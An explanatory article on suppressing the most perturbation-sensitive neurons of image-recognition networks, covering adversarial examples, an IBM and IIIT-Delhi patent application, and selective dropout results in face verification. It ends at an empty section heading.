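# Suppressing the Most Sensitive Neurons of a Vision Model to Resist Adversarial and Altered Inputs

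## How neurons respond to altered inputs, and what suppressing them does

Neuron suppression defends an image-recognition network, a program that assigns a picture to a class such as "dog" or "stop sign", against altered pictures. A change too slight for a person to notice can move a picture into the wrong class. When that happens, some of the network's neurons, its internal units, give outputs far from those they gave for the original picture. The defence ranks the neurons by the size of this difference and silences the top-ranked ones every time the network runs, without retraining it. Versions of the idea range from a 2018 patent application by IBM and the Indian institute IIIT-Delhi to work in 2025 and 2026 on CLIP, a model that links images with text. In all of them, the neurons that an altered picture disturbs most may also be ones the network needs for ordinary pictures.

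### Layers, neurons and activations

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A neural network processes this list through a series of calculations called layers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the final list contains a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

A neuron (patents say "node") is the unit that computes one of these numbers. In the most common design, it multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Its output for a given image is its activation. During training, a program runs a large set of labelled images through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that errors become rarer. Suppression happens later, in what NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the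 deployment stage, when the finished model makes predictions on new, unlabelled data.

Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they use filters (also called channels). A filter is a small set of weights that the network slides across the image, computing the same weighted sum at every position, so its output is a map of activations. A filter whose weights match a vertical edge gives high values wherever the image has one. Researchers often count a filter as a single neuron, as *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) does.

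### Valid and altered inputs

A valid or clean input is an unaltered image that the network should recognise. An altered input is such an image after camera noise, blur or an attacker has changed it. A small change that an attacker has computed to make the network err is an adversarial perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the resulting images their usual name, adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest pixel change that would make a network choose a particular wrong class. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original.

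Adversarial changes do far more damage than random ones of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, so heavy that a person could hardly read them, and 51 per cent were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Experimenters therefore usually limit the size of the attacker's changes, often by capping how much any one pixel may change.

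An attacker ordinarily has to compute a new perturbation for each image, but a universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the labels of most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest extra change that would do so, then reduced the total to fit the size limit. Across six networks, the patterns changed the labels of between 78 and 94 per cent of 50,000 test images. They altered each pixel value by at most 10, on images whose brightest values are around 250. The pattern computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the labels in each of the other five.

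### How a small change becomes a large one

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the adding up of many small changes. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron has 10,000 inputs, that its weights have an average size of 0.1, and that an attacker may change each input by 0.01. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, so all the changes push the total the same way and shift it by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the total by about 0.1. In general, the attacker's shift is the permitted change times the average weight times the number of inputs, so it grows with the number of pixels even though the permitted change to each pixel stays the same.

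Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that networks err because they behave too much like linear functions. That conclusion is disputed. In the experiments of *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), an image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network's response changed slope more often along the attacker's direction than along a random one. The arithmetic for a single neuron holds either way, but it is unclear how far it explains the errors of a whole network.

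Depth adds to the effect because each layer takes the disturbed outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each of the eight weighted layers in the image network AlexNet could enlarge a change. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11 times and, leaving aside the network's normalisation steps, multiply to about 790,000. Actual growth may be far smaller. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a high limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a low enough one would rule them out.

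The growth of the disturbance is visible in the activations. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared the output maps of individual filters for clean photographs and their altered versions. High activations sat mostly on the informative parts of the picture in the clean maps, but spread over irrelevant regions in the altered ones. In one example, the model classified an altered image of a digital clock as a "space heater". According to Xie and colleagues, these false activations can overwhelm the true ones. Their evidence is mostly visual, and they acknowledge that the disturbance was hard to measure.

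In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of images through networks, each pair an original and a changed copy, and measured how much the difference between the two grew from each layer to the next. They used harmless changes to set a normal range for this growth. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, growth went beyond that range at one or more steps in 87.5 per cent of the attacked pairs and 3.6 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, about 70 per cent of an attacked pair's growth came at a single step. The measurements cover whole layers, so a jump could come from a handful of neurons or from thousands.

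To find which neurons change most under attack, a defender needs a sensitivity score for each neuron. Zhang and colleagues use a score that recurs, with variations, throughout this literature. They run a valid image and its adversarial version through the network, take the absolute difference between the neuron's two outputs at every position of its map, and average over the positions and then over many such pairs of images. The *k* neurons with the highest scores in a layer are its sensitive neurons. Zhang and colleagues also measured each neuron's direct contribution to the error by multiplying activations in the second-last layer by the weights that lead to the wrong class, and they report that the sensitive neurons contribute most.

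An older result gives some reason to doubt any scheme that picks out individual neurons. Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated a single neuron with those that scored highest on a random mixture of neurons, and found equally recognisable themes in both sets. They took this to mean that information is held in a layer's activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons. If a perturbation is spread across the layer in the same way, removing a few neurons will remove only part of it, along with part of much other information.

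### Suppression, retraining and dropout

Suppressing a neuron means setting its output to zero while the network runs, scaling that output down, or keeping it from the next layer. A list of zeros and ones, called a mask, records which neurons to silence. The operator usually chooses how many to silence, a number the IBM patent application calls N, though some methods set a fraction or a threshold instead. Suppression doesn't change the network's trained weights, so removing the mask restores the original network.

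Retraining changes the weights. The best-known form used for this purpose is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a network for handwritten digits and cut the error rate on their adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. They also observed that the weights had changed significantly. Adversarial training can take a lot of computing time; Xie and colleagues needed about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors to train one large network this way. Some kinds of retraining do not remove the weakness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network further on images carrying universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network. The new perturbation still changed 76.2 per cent of labels, down from 93.7 per cent before the retraining.

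Suppression, which some authors call "selective dropout", is easy to confuse with ordinary dropout. Ordinary dropout silences a different random set of neurons at each training step so that the network does not depend on any one of them, and all the neurons work again after training. Suppression silences neurons in the trained network, choosing them by their scores. Goodfellow and colleagues list ordinary dropout among the general-purpose training techniques that do not significantly reduce a model's vulnerability to attack.

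### A worked example

A four-node network with invented numbers shows how suppression can both correct and cause errors. The network combines its four activations into a single score, using weights of 1.0, 0.5, −1.0 and 0.4. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B, so a high activation in node 3 counts against class A, while a high activation in any other node counts for it.

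A valid image of class A gives activations of 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 and 1.0. The score is 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.7, so the network correctly answers A. An attacker then alters the image, and the activations become 0.8, 0.9, 2.0 and 0.95. The score falls to 0.8 + 0.45 − 2.0 + 0.38 = −0.37, and the network answers B.

Nodes 1, 2 and 4 have changed by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Node 3 has changed by 1.8, so it ranks first, and it accounts for 1.8 of the 2.07-point drop in the score. With node 3 silenced, the altered image scores 0.8 + 0.45 + 0.38 = 1.63 and the valid one scores 1.9. Both are now classified as A, which corrects the error.

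A valid image of class B might produce activations of 0.3, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.5. The intact network scores it at 0.3 + 0.1 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.9 and correctly answers B. With node 3 silenced, the score is 0.6 and the network answers A. The attack worked through node 3, but that was also the only node that could push the score toward class B. Activations in the most common kind of network are never negative, and the three remaining weights are all positive, so the score can't fall below zero for any image and the defended network never answers B.

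Suppressing more nodes makes the result worse. Silencing node 1, the next in the ranking, along with node 3 cuts the score of the valid A image to 0.9, about half of what it was, and does not recover the B image.

| Image | Activations | All nodes active | Node 3 silenced | Nodes 1 and 3 silenced | Node 3 halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid A | 1.0, 1.0, 0.2, 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Altered A | 0.8, 0.9, 2.0, 0.95 | −0.37 (wrong) | 1.63 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
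| Valid B | 0.3, 0.2, 1.5, 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 (wrong) | 0.3 (wrong) | −0.15 |

The last column shows the gentler option of halving node 3's output. The model then classifies all three images correctly, though the B image only narrowly. Any factor between 0.4 and about 0.8 would work in this example, but that range depends on the numbers chosen, and a stronger attack on node 3 would eliminate it.

A layer of a real network has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and many of them overlap in what they detect, so losing one seldom stops the network from recognising a class. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) hoped to make a network harder to fool by pruning its sensitive neurons, that is, removing them permanently. Removing the most sensitive 20 per cent instead lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. They found no amount of pruning that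 improved robustness while preserving any accuracy. Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference.

Suri and Evans's result may not apply to methods that rank neurons by how much their outputs change, because Suri and Evans define sensitivity differently. They call a neuron sensitive if a small change in its output is enough to flip the network's decision, whether or not any attack produces that change. On the valid A image above, a shift of just over 1.7 in either node 1 or node 3 would flip the answer, so the two nodes are equally sensitive by this measure, although the attack changed node 3's output nine times as much. This measure picks out neurons where small changes can flip decisions, so it is not very surprising that a network does badly without them. Ranking neurons by how much their outputs change may pick out the same neurons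 or quite different ones.

### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of valid inputs that a network classifies correctly, so losing the B image would lower it. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so repairing the A image would raise it. Either figure can mislead on its own. Suri and Evans trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 93.0 per cent, but a strong attack that could change each pixel only slightly succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. A network of the same design, adversarially trained against that type of attack, held the success rate to 50.7 per cent, but its clean accuracy was 78.3 per cent. NIST describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on the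 use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm.

Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in order to get round it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, since existing attacks were tuned against other defences and may fail on a new one for accidental reasons. For instance, a defence may scramble the signals that one attack follows to find a perturbation, while another method can still find it. Their rule is to assume that the attacker knows in full how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can work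 it out by querying the system. A fixed list of random numbers added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A mask that silences the same neurons for every image is also vulnerable, since an attacker who knows or infers it can compute a perturbation against the network with those neurons already silent.

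## The IBM and IIIT-Delhi patent application: a ranked list of nodes and two settings

On 29 January 2018, IBM and IIIT-Delhi applied for a US patent on a fixed mask of this kind. The patent office published the application in August 2019 as number 2019/0236402. *Mitigating False Recognition Of Altered Inputs In Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goswami, Pankanti and colleagues, 2019) describes software that finds the nodes in a trained network that respond differently to altered inputs, and silences some of them while the network runs.

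The inventors define inputs broadly, to include photographs, caricatures, speech recordings, handwriting samples and text in someone's style. An input may have been altered deliberately, to make a network mistake one person for another, or accidentally, by noise in the equipment. Although the title refers to convolutional networks, the inventors expect that engineers could adapt the method to other layered networks. They wanted a defence that did not depend on any particular network design, which may be why they leave so many of its details open.

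The inventors also define a correct answer differently from robust accuracy. They define a "true recognition" as either accepting a valid input or rejecting an altered one. Suppose someone doctors a photograph of Alice so that a face-recognition system takes her for Bob. If the defended system answers "no match", that is a success by the inventors' standard but an error in robust accuracy, which requires the answer "Alice". The inventors' standard suits a door lock, where the main danger is letting in the wrong person. It fits accidental noise less well because, read literally, it would have the system reject a grainy photograph of the right person.

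### Building the two lists

The inventors call the preparatory stage "mitigation enabling". It needs a trained network and a set of valid inputs, each with one or more altered versions, and it runs as follows:

1. The software feeds a valid input to the network and records the nodes' outputs in a matrix, a table with, for example, one column for each layer. Only activations above a threshold count as outputs.
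2. It feeds an altered version of the same input to the network and records the outputs in a second matrix.
3. It compares the matrices node by node. A node may respond more strongly to the altered input or more weakly, and both count as differences.
4. It lists the nodes whose outputs differ, called mitigation nodes, in order of the size of the difference. It also lists the layers that contain them, called mitigation layers, in order of how many mitigation nodes each one holds.
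5. It repeats these steps with other inputs and merges the results into a single list of nodes and a single list of layers.

The difference in step 3 is essentially the score that Zhang and colleagues averaged over many pairs of images. The inventors allow "any suitable method" of merging and say only that it could be statistical. The choice can change which nodes the operator silences. Suppose the operator silences only one node, and across three pairs of images node X changes by 9, 1 and 1, while node Y changes by 3 each time. Averaging the changes puts X first, with 3.7 against 3. Averaging the nodes' positions in the three separate lists puts Y first, because Y changed more than X in two of the three pairs.

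The inventors also do not state how large a difference makes a node a mitigation node in step 4. Almost every node will respond at least slightly differently to an altered image, so if any difference is enough, the ranking of layers is close to a ranking by size. Even with a cutoff, counting nodes favours large layers, so a layer of 100,000 nodes with 1 per cent of them disturbed outranks a layer of 500 nodes with all of them disturbed.

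The inventors' ranking treats rises and falls alike, which creates a different problem. Suppose a node outputs 2.0 for a valid image and 0.1 for the altered one because the attacker has hidden the feature it detects. The difference of 1.9 may put the node near the top of the list. Silencing it removes only 0.1 for the altered image but the full 2.0 for the valid one. Suppression helped with node 3 in the four-node example because that node's signal was false, but it cannot restore a missing signal.

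### N and K

After this preparation the operator has two settings. N is the number of nodes to silence, counted from the top of the node list, and K is the number of layers to silence them in, counted from the top of the layer list. The inventors call both hyperparameters, a word that usually refers to settings an engineer fixes before training, such as how many layers the network has. But N and K apply to a finished network, and the operator can change them at any time without retraining it.

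The software may use default values for the two settings, compute the best values from the network's past performance by machine learning, or take them from a user or another system. The inventors do not explain how the computation would work. It would presumably need a record of which past inputs had been altered and which answers were right, and an operator under attack may not have one.

The software can suppress an output by discarding it, by blocking its path to the next layer while the node keeps computing, or by turning the node off. If the next layer treats the missing value as zero, all three methods give the same answer, because a zero adds nothing to a weighted sum. Turning the node off can also save some computation. The inventors do not describe scaling an output down instead of removing it, which worked for all three images in the four-node example.

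The software silences the same nodes for every image until someone changes N or K, so it does not have to judge whether an image is altered. The defence therefore takes little compute, but the model also processes valid images without those nodes.

### The example with layers P, Q and R

The inventors illustrate the settings with a small network that has three intermediate layers: P with three nodes, Q with five and R with four. When the network processes one valid input and its altered version, the largest difference is at node Q2, followed by Q4 and then P2. These three are the mitigation nodes. Layer Q has two of them and layer P has one, so Q comes first in the list of layers and P second.

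| Setting | Nodes silenced |
|---|---|
| N = 1, K = 1 | Q2 |
| N = 2, K = 1 | Q2, Q4 |
| N = 3, K = 2 | Q2, Q4, P2 |
| N = 3, K not given | Q2, Q4, P2 |
| K = 2, N not given | Q2, Q4, P2 |

If the operator gives only N, the software silences the top N nodes, whichever layers they are in. If the operator gives only K, it silences every mitigation node in the top K layers. With no N to limit the count, this could be a great many nodes in a large network, and the inventors have in mind networks with hundreds of layers and millions of nodes.

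K makes no difference in the first three rows, since N alone would have silenced the same nodes. It matters only when at least one of the top N nodes lies outside the top K layers, and the application's wording allows two readings of that case. Suppose the order were Q2, P2, Q4 and the operator chose N = 2 and K = 1. The software might take the top two nodes, Q2 and P2, then drop P2 because it is outside layer Q, and so silence only Q2. Or it might take the top two nodes within layer Q and silence Q2 and Q4. The inventors' example doesn't show which reading is correct, because both give the same results for its order of nodes.

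The example also shows how much the cutoff matters. If every node had changed at least a little and all of them counted as mitigation nodes, Q would have five, R four and P three. The top two layers would then be Q and R, and with K = 2 the software would leave P2 working although it is the third most disturbed node in the network.

### Too many nodes or too few

According to the inventors, N and K control a trade-off between false recognitions and missed objects. If the software silences more than some threshold number of nodes, false recognitions may fall to an acceptable level, but the network may also miss objects it should recognise, which they call "over-squelch". If it silences fewer, the network keeps its true recognitions but may still make too many false ones. They give no value for the threshold and no way of finding it except tuning. They write that the right setting depends on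 the network, the circumstances of the attacks and how many errors of each kind the operator will accept.

The application's measure of success for tuning is wrong. The inventors define accuracy as the ratio of true recognitions to false ones. In their example, the network receives ten inputs, some valid and some altered, and gets eight right and two wrong. They give the accuracy as "8/2=forty percent", but eight divided by two is four, or 400 per cent. The usual measure, the share of right answers, would be 80 per cent.

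The slip is easy to correct, but even the corrected figure would be a poor guide to choosing N. N is supposed to control the trade-off between accuracy on valid inputs and accuracy on altered ones, and the figure combines the two. Suppose five of the ten inputs are valid and five are altered. An undefended network that gets all the valid inputs and three of the altered ones right scores 80 per cent. A heavily suppressed network that gets three valid inputs and all five altered ones right also scores 80 per cent.

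It also depends on how common attacks are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are altered, a setting that makes the network fail on 1 per cent of valid inputs adds about 100 errors and can correct at most 10. An operator who tuned N on a sample of half valid and half altered inputs could choose a value that made the system worse in ordinary use. Measuring clean accuracy and robust accuracy separately avoids this problem, and the operator can then weight them by the expected rate of attack.

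### The claim about valid inputs

The inventors write that suppressing the nodes will leave the network's recognition abilities "substantially undisturbed" on valid inputs. The application reports no test of this prediction. It names no trained network or set of images, and it gives no error rate with or without suppression. This is not unusual for a patent, since an applicant can describe an invention without reporting tests of it. The same team reports experiments on face recognition in a separate paper, *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Goswami, Ratha and colleagues, 2018).

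The prediction would be safe if valid and altered inputs activated separate sets of nodes. In the inventors' example, a valid input activates one node and an altered input activates a different node in another layer, so silencing the second node would not affect the valid input. But the inventors also allow for nodes that respond to both kinds of input with different strengths, and these nodes help the model process valid inputs. Szegedy and colleagues found that a layer seems to hold information as a whole, rather than in single neurons, which suggests that such shared nodes are common.

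The ranking is based on how much a node's output changes, not on how much the network relies on it, so it does nothing to avoid silencing nodes that matter for valid images. For example, a node that outputs 5.0 for a valid image and 7.0 for the altered one ranks above a node that outputs 0 and 1.5, because its difference is larger. Yet silencing the second node would remove only a false signal, while silencing the first would take 5.0 away from the valid image. Dividing each difference by the node's usual output would reverse the order, but the inventors do not suggest this or any other check on what a node contributes to valid inputs.

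Their own account of the trade-off also limits the claim. If silencing too many nodes causes the model to miss true recognitions, valid inputs can stay undisturbed only while N is small. Whether a small N is enough to stop an attack has to be tested, and the answer probably varies from one network to another.

The inventors also do not consider an attacker who knows of the defence. With a copy of the network, the attacker could run the same procedure on other images and would probably get a similar list of nodes. The attacker would not know N and K, but could compute a perturbation that works at several likely settings.

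### The claims and the grant

A patent's claims are the numbered statements that define what its owner may stop others from doing. This application has twenty. Claim 1 covers a method of suppressing the output of a "mitigation node" in a network that can already recognise objects, so that the network avoids a false recognition when it receives an altered input. It does not mention matrices, differences, ranked lists, N or K. Claim 11 covers the same idea as a software product, and claim 20 covers it as a computer system.

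The ranking appears only in narrower claims that build on these. Claim 3 adds N, claim 4 orders the nodes by the difference between valid and altered outputs, claim 5 adds K, and claim 6 orders the layers. Other claims specify the type of input, such as a face image with a graphical feature added or removed, or a recording with a changed speech feature. Claim 2 adds that the network still recognises a valid input correctly "regardless of the suppressing". This is a condition of the claim, not evidence of how often correct recognition happens.

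Read literally, claim 1 would cover many ways of choosing which nodes to silence, including ones that do not compare activations. But a court would interpret the wording in light of the description, and examiners often require applicants to narrow their claims before they grant a patent. Patent Leaderboard's *Mayank Vatsa*, an unofficial listing of one inventor's patents, records US patent 11,763,159, with the same title and the same five inventors, as issued on 19 September 2023, more than five and a half years after the filing. The claims in force are those of the issued patent, which may be narrower than the twenty published in 2019.

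## Selective dropout in face recognition

The patent application gives no measurements to support its prediction that valid inputs would stay "substantially undisturbed". Goswami and colleagues published the first figures for this kind of defence, which they call selective dropout, in a 2018 conference paper on face recognition. *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition*, a 2019 journal article by Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues, adds a third collection of photographs and several new tests.

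The task in both papers is verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system accepts the pair if the similarity score of the two lists is above a threshold. A lower threshold accepts more genuine pairs but also more pairs of strangers, so Goswami and colleagues report the genuine accept rate at a 1 per cent false accept rate. This is the share of same-person pairs the system accepts when the threshold lets through 1 per cent of different-person pairs. This measure is closer to robust accuracy than to the patent application's standard, because a system that rejects every altered photograph would score badly.

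Each rate comes from a curve drawn for that set of images, so in effect every test has its own threshold, whereas a door lock or passport gate keeps one threshold. If a distortion makes strangers look more alike, such a system would make more false accepts, which this measure does not show.

### The distortions and the computed attacks

Goswami and colleagues used five visible distortions, none of which requires any knowledge of the network:

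- **Grid lines.** Between 4 and 10 black lines, each one pixel thick, run across the image from edge to edge.
- **Flipped high-order bits.** A computer stores a pixel's brightness as eight binary digits. Flipping the first digit changes the brightness by 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, the second by 64 and the third by 32. The journal experiments flipped these digits in 3, 5 and 10 per cent of pixels respectively.
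- **Eye band.** A black band covers the full width of the image at the height of the eyes.
- **Forehead and brow mask.** Software locates the forehead and eyebrows and covers them.
- **Beard.** A mask covers the lower face in the shape of a beard.

They measured the damage on four face-recognition networks and a commercial matcher that does not use deep learning. The photographs came from two public collections. MEDS supplied 858 frontal images of 518 people, and PaSC supplied 4,688 images of 293 people, generally of lower quality. In each test they distorted a random half of the images.

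VGG-Face accepted 78.4 per cent of genuine pairs on the original MEDS images. Grid lines cut this to 50.3 per cent, flipped bits to 45.0 and the eye band to 10.9. On PaSC the rate fell from 54.3 per cent to 3.2 with grid lines and 1.3 with flipped bits. The commercial matcher's rate fell less with grid lines on PaSC, from 40.3 to 24.3 per cent, but the eye band reduced it to zero. Image quality seems to matter, since the damage grew steadily when Goswami and colleagues shrank the MEDS photographs before altering them.

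The PaSC figures for grid lines and flipped bits are surprisingly low. If a random half of the images are distorted, about a quarter of the pairs contain two untouched photographs. At the original threshold, those pairs alone should have kept the rate near 13.6 per cent. A rate of 3.2 per cent suggests that the threshold had to rise because distorted photographs of different people resembled one another. In a system with a fixed threshold, grid lines would then cause it to accept strangers as well as reject the right people.

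The conference paper also covers two computed attacks, DeepFool and universal perturbations. DeepFool takes small steps from the original image towards the nearest boundary with another class until the network's answer changes. The resulting changes are hard to see. Goswami and colleagues computed these attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then applied them to faces, so the attacks were not tailored to the test images. The journal article adds two more computed attacks that are also nearly invisible.

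### Scoring and silencing the filters

To find the sensitive filters, Goswami and colleagues took 10,000 face images from a separate collection, Multi-PIE, and applied each of the five distortions to 2,000 of them. They then ran every image and its distorted version through the network and gave each filter a score:

εᵢⱼ = Σₖ ‖φᵢⱼ(Iₖ) − φᵢⱼ(I′ₖ)‖

Here φᵢⱼ is the output map of filter *j* in layer *i*, Iₖ is a distorted image and I′ₖ is the undistorted original. The double bars stand for a norm, which gives the size of a whole map of differences as a single number, in this case the square root of the sum of the squared differences at every position. The filter's score is the sum of these numbers over all 10,000 pairs of images.

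The choice of filters then depends on two settings. The first, η (eta), is the number of layers to act on, taken in order of their combined filter scores. The second, κ (kappa), is the fraction of filters to silence in each of those layers, starting with the highest scores. Goswami and colleagues chose both by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best verification performance on the training images. They silenced the chosen filters by setting their weights to zero.

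Like the patent application's ranking, the sum is not normalised for the usual size of a filter's output. It also grows with the size of the map. If every position changes by the same amount, the norm grows with the square root of the number of positions, so a 200 by 200 map scores ten times as high as a 20 by 20 map. Filters in the same layer normally have maps of the same size, so this does not change their order within the layer, but it favours early layers, where maps are usually larger. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over positions. Goswami and colleagues do not state how they combined the filter scores, but if they added them, layers with many filters also gained an advantage.

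The sum also weights some distortions more than others, although each has 2,000 images. If the eye band typically changes a filter's map ten times as much as the grid lines do, it contributes ten times as much to the score. The highest-scoring filters may then be the ones that respond to large black areas, and silencing them may do little to counter thin lines.

κ sets the fraction of filters to silence in each chosen layer, whereas the patent application's N counts nodes from the top of a single list. With κ at 5 per cent, a layer of 512 filters loses about 26 and a layer of 64 loses 3. No layer can lose most of its filters, whereas a large N combined with a small K could empty one. The disadvantage of κ is that every chosen layer loses the same share, however the disturbance is distributed. Suppose an attack badly disturbs 40 of the 400 filters in one layer and 2 of the 400 in another.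 With κ at 5 per cent, the method silences 20 in each, which leaves 20 disturbed filters working in the first layer and removes 18 nearly undisturbed ones from the second. An N of 42 would have silenced exactly the disturbed filters, provided that their scores were comparable across layers.

In addition to suppressing neurons, selective dropout cleans the image with a median filter before the network runs. The filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 25 pixels in the 5 by 5 square around it. A line one pixel thick takes up about 5 of the 25, so the filter removes it. It also removes most scattered pixels with flipped bits, but it cannot restore eyes behind a black band.

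### What the method recovered

Goswami and colleagues tested the method on VGG-Face and LightCNN, which has fewer layers. In the table, "corrected" results use both the median filter and the suppression, and all rates are genuine accept rates in per cent at a 1 per cent false accept rate. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the gain as a share of the loss caused by the distortions.

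| Network and photographs | Original | Distorted | Corrected | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face, MEDS | 78.4 | 30.5 | 40.6 | 21% |
| VGG-Face, PaSC | 54.3 | 14.6 | 24.8 | 26% |
| LightCNN, MEDS | 89.3 | 41.6 | 61.3 | 41% |
| LightCNN, PaSC | 60.5 | 25.9 | 36.2 | 30% |

The correction helps in all four cases, but most of the loss remains. VGG-Face still rejects about three in four genuine pairs on PaSC. Goswami and colleagues do not report the corrected results separately for each distortion, so the gain could come mostly from images with thin lines and scattered pixels, which a median filter removes.

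VGG-Face's rate on undistorted images is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the journal article, Goswami and colleagues give it as 60.1 per cent on MEDS and 31.2 per cent on PaSC, rather than 78.4 and 54.3. The conference paper has the higher figures in its tables, but its text describes a 28.1-point drop to 3.2 per cent on PaSC, which fits the lower figure. If the lower figures are right, the method recovered 34 per cent of the loss on MEDS and 61 per cent on PaSC, but the gain is about ten points either way.

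The journal article adds results for MBGC, a collection of 34,729 images of 570 people. The distortions lowered scores much less here than in the earlier tests. With the larger of two image sizes, LightCNN fell from 88.5 to 75.9 per cent and the method raised it to 86.4, while VGG-Face fell from 52.7 to 44.3 and the method raised it to 50.3. Across both sizes and both networks, the method recovered between 70 and 94 per cent of the loss. The gains of 5 to 11 points were no larger than in the earlier tests, but they make up a larger share of the loss because the loss was smaller.

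### Suppression apart from the median filter

The conference paper by Goswami and colleagues gives no figures for suppression without the median filter, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the filter. The journal article gives these figures. On PaSC, VGG-Face went from 14.6 per cent to 19.4 with the median filter alone, 21.0 with suppression alone and 24.8 with both. LightCNN on MEDS went from 41.6 to 52.5, 57.4 and 61.3 respectively. Suppression alone did better than the median filter alone in all eight combinations of network and image set. On MEDS and PaSC, it recovered between 13 and 33 per cent of the loss, which is a fairer measure of this defence than the 21 to 41 per cent in the table.

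The conference paper also does not give the chosen values of η and κ. The journal article reports VGG-Face results for a grid of nine settings, all with the median filter on. The corrected figures of 40.6 and 24.8 match the results for three layers and 5 per cent.

| Layers (η) | MEDS, κ = 3% | MEDS, κ = 5% | MEDS, κ = 10% | PaSC, κ = 3% | PaSC, κ = 5% | PaSC, κ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
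| 1 | 34.1 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 19.7 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 38.6 | 40.6 | 41.2 | 22.7 | 24.8 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 37.5 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 18.7 |

PaSC results fall quickly away from the best setting. Doubling κ from 5 to 10 per cent in three layers lowers the PaSC result by 5.5 points but raises the MEDS result by 0.6. At three of the nine settings, the PaSC result is worse than the 19.4 per cent that the median filter achieves without suppression. This is the first measured case of what the patent application calls over-squelch. The limit on κ is lower for poor photographs than for good ones, so an operator who tuned κ on sharp images could easily exceed it when a camera produces blurred ones.

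### The detector

Unlike the software in the patent application, selective dropout acts only on images that a detector has flagged as distorted, and every other image goes through the intact network. The detector also works from activations. Goswami and colleagues ran 40,000 undistorted faces through the network and recorded the average output of every unit in each layer. For a new image, they measure how far each layer is from its average with the Canberra distance:

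Ψᵢ(I, μ) = Σ_z |φᵢ(I)_z − μᵢ_z| / (|φᵢ(I)_z| + |μᵢ_z|)

Here φᵢ(I)_z is the output of unit *z* in layer *i* for the image, and μᵢ_z is that unit's average. Each unit adds between 0 and 1 to the distance, whatever the usual size of its outputs. A unit with an average of 2 that outputs 4 adds 2/6, or 0.33, and a unit with an average of 200 that outputs 202 adds 2/402, or 0.005. The filter score would treat these two changes as equal. On MEDS, the Canberra distance detected distorted images at least 4.6 per cent more accurately than the three other distance measures that Goswami and colleagues tried. They did not use it to rank filters.

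Each image yields one distance per intermediate layer, 20 for VGG-Face and 13 for LightCNN. A support vector machine, which learns the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, uses these distances to classify the image as distorted or undistorted. Goswami and colleagues trained it on 10,000 distorted and 10,000 undistorted Multi-PIE faces. With VGG-Face, its accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent on PaSC for every distortion and between 84.4 and 86.8 per cent on MEDS. With LightCNN, it was between 81.7 and 93.2 per cent on PaSC and about 92 per cent on MEDS, except for grid lines, where it fell to 68.4 per cent.

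Those figures apply to types of distortion that the detector had seen in training. In the journal article, Goswami and colleagues left out one type of attack at a time, treating the five visible distortions as one type, and tested on the type left out. Accuracy was then between 50.6 and 63.6 per cent, compared with 50 for random guessing. They point out that two rival detectors did worse, at 32 to 47 per cent, but detectors that do worse than chance are a poor standard of comparison.

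### The cost on valid images

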